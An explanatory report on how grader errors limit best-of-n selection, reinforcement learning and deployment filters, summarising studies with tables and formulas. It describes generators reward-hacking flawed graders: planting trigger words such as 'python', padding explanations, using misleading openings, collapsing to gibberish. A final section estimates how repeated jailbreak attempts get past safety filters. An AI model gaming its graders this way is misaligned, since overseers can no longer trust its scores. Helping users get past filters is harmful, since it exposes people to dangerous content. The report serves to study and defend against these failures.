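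| Attempt | Correct programs added | Wrong programs added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does more than about five times as much, the developer shouldn't use the model at all. The best stopping point varies between models. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but gradually for Code Llama, so many more attempts were worthwhile with Code Llama when wrong programs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

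The same pattern appears in mathematics. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, used a checker that compared a model's final answer with the known one, then had three mathematicians with PhDs re-examine a sample of the approved solutions. The mathematicians judged 28 percent wrong on problems where the checker approved a solution within the first two attempts, 35 percent where approval took three or four attempts, and 49 percent where it took five to eight. These figures are high partly because some solutions reached the right final answer by unsound reasoning. Two AI judges found the same trend but far fewer errors, at most 24 percent in the hardest group. An experiment that only checks final answers would count all the solutions judged wrong as correct.

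### Two meanings of "false-positive rate"

Papers on selection use the term "false-positive rate" for two different quantities. In their main results, Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of approved programs that are wrong, which is 1 − a/s for a single task. Rao and colleagues use the same kind of measure. Iyengar and Mukherjee and colleagues mean f, the share of wrong answers that the grader approves.

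The share of wrong programs that pass, f, can rise while the share of approved programs that are wrong falls. In Iyengar's analysis of 17 models on HumanEval, f rose almost steadily with the model's ability, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, whose main results show that the false-positive rate, measured among approved programs, falls as models get stronger. Both findings can be true because a stronger model may make far fewer mistakes, even if each one is harder to catch. Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 programs, 900 of them wrong, and 1.5 percent of the wrong ones pass. If the 100 correct programs also pass, about 12 percent of approved programs are wrong. If a strong model writes only 100 wrong programs out of 1,000 and 31 percent of them pass, that share falls to about 3 percent.

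When a grader returns a score, a developer can correct much of this effect by adjusting the pass mark for each generator. Iyengar compared the wrong answers that a large and a small Llama model gave on the mathematics problems in MATH-500. With a fixed pass mark, the large model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of 19 reward models. When Iyengar set the pass mark separately for each Llama model, so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, the large model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19. The reward models had scored the large model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong. A pass mark that suits one generator may therefore be too lenient for its successor.

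### Wrong answers that fool most judges

A developer might try to reduce false accepts by taking a majority vote among several AI judges. By the odds formula, this raises the ceiling only if it increases τ/f. Iyengar tested majority voting on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using existing verdicts from eight judges and picking a judge at random for each call.

On MATH-500, a single call approved 93 percent of correct answers and 51 percent of wrong ones. Taking the majority vote of nine calls raised these rates to 95.5 and 53 percent. The vote changed the final success rate by no more than 0.3 points, because a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each approved by at least six of the eight judges.

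A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict most judges favor. In an example from Iyengar, 60 percent of wrong answers are convincing, and a judge approves these 75 percent of the time. A judge approves the rest 5 percent of the time. Overall, a single judge approves 47 percent of wrong answers, but a very large panel approves 60 percent, because it passes all the convincing ones and none of the others.

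Voting can still help when few wrong answers convince most judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting over nine judge calls reduced false accepts by a quarter and approved more of the correct answers. This raised the success rate by 1.2 points with four samples and 4.8 points with 64.

Judges from different companies can still make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for averaging correlated graders, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent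 judges, and a panel of any size at that correlation would be equivalent to at most 2.6. When all nine gave the same label, it was correct only 91 percent of the time. The task required judgement about everyday language, on which people often disagree, so the figures may differ for mathematics or code.

### Choosing the top-scored answer

When the system sends the highest-scoring answer, the average precision of approved answers no longer sets the limit. As n grows, the winner comes almost always from the very top of the scale, so in the end only precision there matters. If the grader uses a fixed set of scores, the chance that the winner is correct is the sum over all scores of

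(chance that this is the highest score among n samples) × (share of answers with this score that are correct)

Suppose two graders each give the top score to 1 percent of answers, a high score to 19 percent and a low score to the remaining 80 percent. Only 40 percent of the top-scored answers are correct with grader A, while all of them are with grader B. With both graders, 90 percent of the high-scored answers are correct and nearly all the low-scored ones are wrong. Slightly more of the low-scored answers are correct with grader A, so that the generator's accuracy is the same in both cases.

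| Grader | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 52% | 80% | 66% | 44% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 54% | 89% | 95% | 99% | 100% |

With four samples, the graders look almost equally good. With 256, grader B is more than twice as accurate as grader A, which is overoptimized. If a system used grader A only to approve answers, and accepted both high and top scores, its accuracy could reach at most 87.5 percent and would not decline as n grew.

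*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a general explanation of such differences. Each pass mark gives a grader one pair of accept rates, f and τ. Plotting τ against f for every possible pass mark produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a single question, this curve and p determine the accuracy of both best-of-n and resampling until approval, so two graders with the same curve would perform identically even if their designs were very different.

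For best-of-n, the derivation starts from the ways in which a wrong answer can win. Rank a wrong sample by the share f of wrong samples that score higher, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Another sample scores lower with probability

ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − τ(f))

The wrong sample wins if all n − 1 others score lower. Since any of the n samples could be the wrong winner,

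accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) × ∫ ψ(f)^(n−1) df, taken from 0 to 1

For large n, the integral depends almost entirely on values of f near zero, where ψ is largest. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, accuracy approaches mp / (mp + 1 − p) as n grows. Because m is the value of τ/f at the strictest pass marks, this limit is the precision ceiling for a grader that approves only the highest scores. Resampling approaches the same limit as the pass mark gets stricter.

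For the same average number of samples, resampling does at least as well as best-of-n if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that answers with higher scores are always at least as likely to be correct. This condition also rules out overoptimization. If the grader is perfect and each draft has a 20 percent chance of being correct, resampling needs five draws on average and always ends with a correct answer, while best-of-5 fails 33 percent of the time because all five drafts are wrong. Best-of-5 also uses five drafts when the first is already correct, whereas resampling saves those draws for harder cases. In practice, resampling takes an unpredictable number of draws and is difficult to run in parallel.

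Results at small n also don't reliably predict results at large n. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any best-of-n curve with a limit below 100 percent, other graders could have curves that match it almost exactly up to any chosen n but then approach 0 or 100 percent. The best-of-2 result depends only on p and the area under the whole ROC curve, while the limit depends on the ROC curve's slope at one corner. Predicting results at large n therefore requires labelled examples of the answers the grader scores highest, which are rare in an ordinary test set.

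The experiments agreed with the theory. Language models rated answers from 0 to 10, and the score was the average of five ratings. On individual GSM8K questions, the measured ROC curves predicted accuracy closely. Across all of GSM8K and MATH-500, resampling did better for the same average number of samples, but the advantage disappeared as that number grew. On GSM8K, a small and a large Qwen grader performed equally well with few samples, but the large one did better with more.

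Iyengar's results on real graders show that neither choosing the top-scored answer nor accepting one that reaches a pass mark is always better. Choosing the answer scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many weaker graders, gave 86 to 93 percent accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81 percent when judges approved answers. On GPQA, the same method gave only about 43 percent, less than a single judge call. On real software bugs from SWE-Bench Verified, choosing the top-scored fix beat every fixed pass mark tested when there were two or more attempts. This doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, because Iyengar fixed the number of attempts and counted a failure when nothing passed. With a single attempt, a pass mark of 0.5 reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because it blocked correct fixes and there was no second try.

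The formulas assume that a larger pool contains more answers of the same kind, but variety among correct answers may also help. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports that with Gemini 1.5 Pro, selection became more accurate as the pool grew, even when the researchers counted only questions whose pool contained a correct answer. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to include a clearly argued correct solution, which the grader can recognize more easily.

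Using a grader to steer unfinished solutions is riskier than using it to choose among finished ones. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared guided search with plain repeated sampling. In one setting, guided search was more than 20 percent ahead with one sample but about 5 percent behind with 32, and the decline was worse on harder problems. False rejects probably do more harm here, because discarding a promising first step also discards every correct solution that would have followed from it.

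The precision ceiling also applies to the optimum of training with a pass-or-fail reward, because the proportion of exploits among accepted answers to a given question stays the same. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as the KL penalty shrinks to zero, this optimum approaches the results of resampling until approval. On a single question, the trained generator would then be correct with probability a/s, as often as the original generator with unlimited retries.

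## Training experiments in which true reward is also measured

The precision ceiling describes the best solution to a training objective, but a real run may not reach that solution. Experimenters can measure the actual result by training a generator against a flawed grader while a better reference scores the same outputs. The reference's score, or true reward, does not affect training. Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model as the reference. Newer experiments use exact answers or panels of stronger models, and some vary the type of grader error as well as its frequency.

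### A more accurate grader that failed in training

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with known answers. Rules that compare the final answer with the known one almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject about 14 percent of correct ones, for example when the answer is "180 minutes" and the key has "3 hours". The team therefore added a language model as a second grader to check only the answers that the rules had rejected.

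The second grader was a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, which the team used both before and after fine-tuning it to check answers. Fine-tuning made it a better grader by the usual measures. Precision, the share of approved answers that were correct, rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and recall, the share of correct answers that the grader approved, rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

In training, the fine-tuned grader did worse than the original model. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o, whose verdicts had agreed closely with those of human checkers, graded the generator's answers to 1,000 training questions as a reference. The fine-tuned grader's score stayed close to the reference score for about 450 steps. Then it rose sharply, the reference score fell steeply and training collapsed. The generator had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish.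 This did not happen in the run with the rules alone or the run with the rules and the original model. At their best checkpoints, the three runs averaged 55.0 percent on mathematics tests with the rules alone, 57.3 percent with the rules and the original model, and 55.6 percent with the rules and the fine-tuned grader.

Huang and colleagues then attacked the graders directly with 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 problems. They also trained against xVerify-3B, a grader that gives its verdict without writing reasoning first. The precision and recall figures cover only answers the rules had rejected.

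| Second grader | Precision | Recall | Fooled by symbols | Fooled by gibberish | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | Stable |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | Collapsed |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | Stable |

The graders' accuracy did not predict their robustness. Another fine-tuned grader, general-verifier, matched xVerify-3B's precision and had higher recall, but misleading openings such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct" fooled it 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for xVerify-3B.

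The attack results didn't fully predict training either. The original model was almost as easy to fool with symbols as the fine-tuned one, and easier to fool with gibberish, but the generator never exploited these weaknesses. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to find them. It may also have been luck, and a different run might have found them. Resistance to attack is therefore reassuring, but a grader that lacks it may still get through a particular training run without being exploited.

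### Why training tolerates random errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random grading errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right or wrong, and systematic if it also depends on something else, such as a keyword in the output. A generator can learn to exploit only the systematic errors, for example by writing the keyword.

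Let τ again be the share of correct outputs that the grader approves, and f the share of wrong ones. If errors are random, a correct output earns τ points on average and a wrong one earns f. Raising every score equally changes nothing on average, so the strength of the average update depends on the difference

J = τ − f

which statisticians call Youden's J. If the grader reverses 40 percent of its verdicts at random, τ is 0.6, f is 0.4 and J is 0.2. The average update still points the right way, at about a fifth of its usual strength. At 50 percent J is zero and the scores contain no information. Beyond that, training rewards wrong answers more than right ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the same question with a model of competing ways of reasoning, in which the sign of J decides whether noise slows learning or reverses it.

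In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random 40 percent of them, giving a point for each wrong answer and nothing for each correct one. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent under correct rewards. When they reversed the rewards for half the problems, training failed, as the formula predicts.

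Much of that gain may have needed no information about correctness. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the generator for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.2 percent, then fell because the generator kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for a final answer. The base model could evidently solve many of these problems already and mainly needed to learn to work through them. A task that required new knowledge might tolerate much less noise.

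Other models tolerate less reward error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment when 30 percent of questions had reversed rewards. J was still 0.4, so the formula predicts only slower learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of reward labels corrupted. With 50 percent corrupted, Llama models got worse in those subjects and Qwen models got worse on graph problems.

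A figure as high as 70 percent is possible because a wrong answer key, unlike a reversed reward, rewards only the outputs that reproduce its particular mistake. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates active wrong labels, which the generator sometimes produces, from inactive ones, which it never does. With an inactive label, every output for that question scores zero, so no output gains an advantage over another.

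Inactive labels, which are wrong answers that the model never writes, don't mislead it, but they can take the place of examples it needed. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 800 questions after replacing some of the answers with strings it was very unlikely to write. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 44.5 percent with a tenth of the answers replaced and 36.1 percent with half replaced.

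*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used wrong labels taken from a model's own mistakes. It found no safe level of such labels and measured losses in performance when 20 to 30 percent of the labels were wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss across five mathematics tests grew from 1.5 points with 10 percent of the labels wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

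### A single word that ruins training

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on the same task, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can work out the correct answer and so calculate the true reward exactly. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which got about 20 percent of the sums right at the start. Each run lasted 500 steps of 256 outputs. The runs differed only in the error that the researchers planted in the grader.

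| Planted error | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects any answer with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves answers within 10 percent of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
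| Approves anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors did relatively little damage, although OLMo lost more than 13 points in one case, and a developer with a fixed budget could not treat that loss as only a delay. Systematically rejecting correct answers that contained the marker did almost no harm, because the generator learned to leave it out. The models kept learning even when the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

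Systematic false accepts did far more damage, and the amount depended on what the generator wrote along with the trigger. When the trigger was "Certainly", the generator put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic. Soon nearly every output passed, so the scores no longer differed and learning stalled. When the trigger was "python", the generator wrote something resembling a computer program and then made up the program's output, since it had no means of running code. The grader accepted these answers every time, so the model learned to produce them instead of the arithmetic it could already do.

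Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage. For each base output, they take the true reward, subtract the average for the same question and divide by the standard deviation. They then average the results over the outputs that contain the trigger. A positive value means that these outputs are, on average, better than the others. They chose 51 three-word phrases, each present in 5 to 15 percent of base outputs, and trained a separate generator with each phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show how frequency and conditional advantage interact.

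| Trigger | Share of base outputs | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The first two phrases are about equally strong signs of a wrong answer, but "reason step by" is roughly twice as common as "Let me verify". That difference was enough to make training fail completely with "reason step by" and go nearly normally with "Let me verify". In the failed run, the generator ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" disappeared because correct answers without it earned the same reward and spread faster. The two phrases with a positive advantage spread along with correct answers, so even the rarer one held training back.

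The collapse is much worse than the optimum for pass-or-fail rewards would suggest. If every question were alike, with 20 percent of base outputs correct and 12.8 percent containing the trigger, about 60 percent of accepted outputs would be correct, and the optimum would preserve that share. The actual run ended at 2 percent, far below this precision ceiling. A likely reason is that the same trigger phrase works on every question, so rewarding it once makes it more common everywhere, whereas correct arithmetic takes longer to learn.

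An exploit also has to work reliably. When "python" got approval only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the generator no longer exploited the trigger, and training was close to normal. An invented output then received half a point on average, while a correct answer always received one, so correct arithmetic could get a higher reward. Gupta and Joshi attribute this result to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that measure uses only the true reward, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger works.

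This suggests a possible defence, which Egashira and colleagues did not test. If a developer picked one of several graders at random for each output, an exploit of one grader would work only part of the time. The graders would have to be vulnerable to different exploits, and the experiments with panels of judges show that such graders are hard to get.

The harm from a grader's flaw depends as much on the model being trained as on the grader. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same flaw did it no harm, as Turner's argument about unsampled outputs implies. But that model collapsed when the grader approved nearly correct answers, unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01 percent, whereas the base models had only levelled off. The instruction-tuned model could probably produce near misses so easily that it had nothing to gain from exact answers.

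A lower error rate does not guarantee a better result either. When Egashira and colleagues made the grader approve near misses on only one side of the true value, it accepted fewer wrong answers than before. Training went worse, especially for OLMo, perhaps because the grader now rewarded the generator for guessing consistently high or low.

They also tested whether occasional correct grading could repair the damage. Using the exact grader once every ten steps was enough to delay training that would otherwise have plateaued. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it every second step. Even then, the generator usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. Refreshing a grader could work better, because the flawed version would not return after each correction.

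The main results held across three random seeds, and a shorter run with a model of 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

### Two graders with the same kinds of error

Planted errors are easy to study but simpler than those of a real AI judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using AI judges whose errors were not planted. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as whether the answer mentions a particular fact. The judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weight of the criteria marked as met divided by the total weight.

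The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and 75.8 percent of scientific ones. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92.1 percent in both subjects. The panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, though the panel is not an exact measure of true reward.

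To find out what training was teaching at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly approved criteria, which the judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the checkpoint 25 steps earlier. Their exploitation rate is

weight of newly approved criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly approved criteria

If an answer gains approval on four equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects one of them, the exploitation rate is 25 percent. This measure probably understates the problem, because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member approves it.

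| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When the generator was trained with the weaker judge, that judge's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off. By the end, most of the credit the generator had learned to get was undeserved. Its quality also fell on HealthBench, a separate medical test, where its score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The generator trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

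As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger generators did not exploit the grader more. For generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate under the weaker judge again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. A little over a third of the undeserved approvals were for answers that met only part of a criterion, a similar share were for claims the judge had read into the answer, and the rest were for answers that were merely on the right topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes. The error rate can therefore matter a great deal among graders that fail in the same ways.

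Using a stronger judge did not correct the flaws in the rubrics. On medical questions, panel models using the rubric preferred the generator trained with the stronger judge on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same models judged overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the original generator on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized false or irrelevant claims, so even a judge that applied every criterion perfectly would have rewarded long, unreliable answers.

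A developer who can't use a panel may still be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the generator write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weaker judge's score didn't indicate when to stop. But the method compares the generator with a version of itself that follows the rubric, so it can't reveal a bad rubric. Each setting also had only one training run, so the differences between judges could be partly due to chance.

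### Auditing a grader before training

A developer would prefer to find a dangerous grader before paying for a training run. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could measure a grader's errors exactly and then observe how those errors affected training.

The task is to explain decisions by an access-control system, which allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. These features have 124,416 possible combinations. A program can check them all and work out exactly which features each decision depends on. The generator, a language model with 4 billion parameters, names the features that it thinks decided a case. Apart from small penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision, the true reward is

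2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of the features an explanation names that matter, and recall is the share of a sufficient set of reasons that it names. If three features matter and an explanation names exactly those three, it scores 1. If it names eight, including those three, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and the score is 0.55.

The researchers made seven flawed versions of this exact grader. One checked only whether the named features were sufficient to settle the decision, so it gave full marks to the explanation with eight features. Another checked recall but not precision. A third checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Of the other four, one misread features at random, one treated similar features as the same, one used a rule list with one rule missing, and one used an AI judge to identify the named features.

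The audit needs no training. The team wrote explanations of known quality for 60 cases, including precise, incomplete and padded ones, then calculated each grader's selection error and signed gap. The selection error is the probability that the grader prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. The signed gap is the average of the grader's score minus the true reward, so it is positive when the grader overrates explanations. The generator began with a true reward of 0.731, and each training run lasted 150 steps. Two values in the table come from runs with different random seeds.

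| Grader | Selection error | True reward after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improved |
| Sufficiency only | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | Exploited |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | Exploited |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 | Little learning |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | Learning diluted |
| Similar features merged | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
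| One rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
| AI judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | No clear harm |

In the first run with the sufficiency grader, the grader's score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The generator had learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of features it named rose from 6.0 to 7.5. Its explanations stayed an ordinary length, so a developer watching for long answers would have missed the change. The recall-only grader led to the same behaviour.

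The grader that looked only at decisions had by far the highest selection error, because it could not distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. Its perfect score was as misleading as the 0.940 reached with padding. But it did less damage than padding, because almost every explanation stated the right decision and scored 1, so the generator had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

The results for random misreading are harder to reconcile with the idea that training tolerates random errors. A 15 percent chance of misreading each of ten features affects 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80 percent, of explanations. True reward ended about as low as in the padding runs. The noisy grader's own score fell even further than true reward, which would alert a developer, while the sufficiency grader gave near-perfect scores.

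Arunkumar and colleagues summarize their first set of runs with a formula. Let s be the selection error and u the share of training steps in which the scores differ enough to cause an update. Then

loss of true reward ≈ c × s × u

with c = 1.81 for graders that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. The factor u explains why the decision-only grader did limited damage. Only 13 of its 150 steps produced an update, so the formula predicts a loss of about 0.08. The actual loss, relative to training with the exact grader, was about twice that. A developer can estimate u from a short trial run.

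The formula's numbers did not hold up when the team repeated the work with different software, two base models and several training settings. The sufficiency grader did some damage in all ten repeat runs, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven. But the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and the formula's constants fell to 0.565 and 0.175. The size of the trainable modules, numerical precision and longer training did not explain the difference. The four types of outcome did recur, and graders that overrate again did more damage for a given selection error. The audit therefore predicts the kind of failure better than its size.

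One repeat run also supports the idea that a generator must be capable enough to find an exploit. When the researchers gave a Phi model more initial training, which raised its starting true reward from 0.672 to 0.764, the damage from the sufficiency grader grew from 0.017 to 0.087.

An audit of this kind can detect only errors that its test examples contain. It detected padding because the team had included padded explanations. The chatbot company would have to include both confident wrong answers and hedged correct ones, and have fact-checkers identify which are correct. Few open-ended tasks have anything like the exact program that supplied the true rewards here.

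### How far the pattern holds across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a grader's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the generator can find and reproduce it. Several experiments in their survey fit this conclusion well. Wang and colleagues planted eight biases in a judge. Generators began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. In another experiment, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points without affecting accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps.

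Whether a generator learns to exploit a judge can depend on chance. Li, Wu and Liu trained ten generators against the same judge on mathematics problems, and five collapsed, mostly by giving empty answers. A developer who trained only one generator could easily have concluded that the judge was safe.

Random errors fit the pattern less well. In one surveyed study, they lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model, under a fixed training budget and a KL penalty. The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed. Lv and colleagues argue that reversing rewards for individual outputs has little effect, so they reversed them for whole questions. But according to Gupta and Joshi, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found the opposite. Reversing the rewards for up to 15 percent of whole groups of outputs kept the best result within 2 points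 of normal, while reversing them for 10 percent of individual outputs led to a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points.

The survey is also not an independent test. Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues. They call a false accept exploitable if the generator can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. If researchers can identify an exploitable false accept only by watching a run collapse, the rule can be made to fit any result after the fact, so it predicts nothing. The experiment with three-word phrases is stronger evidence, because the team measured each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage before training began.

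The surveyed studies cover a narrow range of models. Of the 46 that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, and few generators had more than 32 billion parameters. Qwen models may be unusual, since random rewards raised one model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while other model families gained little or got worse. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test questions.

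Rare exploits are also unlikely to appear in short runs. A run by Egashira and colleagues sampled 128,000 outputs, so an exploit with a base rate of one in a million had about a 12 percent chance of appearing. It would almost certainly appear in a run as long as DeepSeek's for R1-Zero. A grader that works for a few hundred steps with a small generator may therefore fail in a full-scale run.

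## Evidence from filters on deployed systems

A deployment filter checks the outputs of a fixed generator, which does not learn from the verdicts as it would in training. For example, OpenAI runs a monitor in ChatGPT's image tool that checks each request and each finished image, and blocks those that violate its policy. If nobody adapts to the verdicts, such a filter needs only good average-case accuracy, which means catching most ordinary bad outputs and blocking few good ones.

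### Misses and wrong blocks per million outputs

Suppose a generator produces a million outputs and 1,000 of them are bad. A filter catches 95 percent of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the good ones.

| | Blocked | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 950 | 50 |
| Good outputs | 4,995 | 994,005 |

The filter reduces the share of bad outputs that users receive from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. An output that it misses becomes only 0.6 percent more frequent, since almost everything passes. But only 950 of the 5,945 blocks are correct, or 16 percent, because good outputs outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1. If b is the share of outputs that are bad, c the catch rate and r the false-reject rate, then

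share of blocks that are correct = cb / (cb + r(1 − b))

Raising the catch rate to 99 percent barely changes the share of blocks that are correct, while cutting the false-reject rate to 0.05 percent raises it to 66 percent. The base rate matters just as much. On a service where only 1 output in 100,000 is bad, the original filter would be right in about one block out of 530. Precision measured on a test set is therefore a poor estimate of precision in service. OpenAI (2026) evaluated its classifier for images of child sexual abuse both on a test set and in service, and its model card has a separate section on interpreting the precision measured in service.

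The number of good outputs a filter blocks rises quickly as its threshold gets stricter. Suppose that 1,000 of a million outputs are bad, and that a stricter threshold raises the catch rate from 95 to 99 percent and the false-reject rate from 0.5 to 2 percent. The filter then stops 40 more bad outputs and blocks 14,985 more good ones, or about 375 for each additional bad output stopped. That would be too many if the bad outputs were rude answers, but might be acceptable if they gave help with a weapon.

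Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls this deliberate strictness a safety margin. It set a larger margin for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model with strong hacking abilities, than for its earlier models. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, from Understanding AI, reports that the question "What is protein?" set off the filters, though the same question soon got a normal answer. Flagged requests went to a weaker model instead of being refused, so each false reject did less harm. Less than 5 percent of traffic was rerouted this way, according to Bansal in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*.

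### What happens when users try again

These figures assume that people accept a block. Someone who wants a harmful answer may rewrite the request and try again. If the filter misses each try with probability m, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one of k tries passes = 1 − (1 − m)^k

If a filter catches 95 percent of attempts to get past it, a user who makes ten attempts has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a user who makes fifty has a 92 percent chance. To keep the chance over fifty attempts below 1 percent, the filter would have to miss only 0.02 percent of attempts. The calculation is the same as for best-of-n sampling, but here the user draws the samples and knows what a success looks like.

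Current models' safeguards fail often enough in tests that repeated attempts matter. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 percent chance of breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance of breaking those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 13 percent of the time against Astra and 44 percent of the time against Neon. The tests cover all of a model's safeguards, including its own refusals, so the filters' contribution is unknown.

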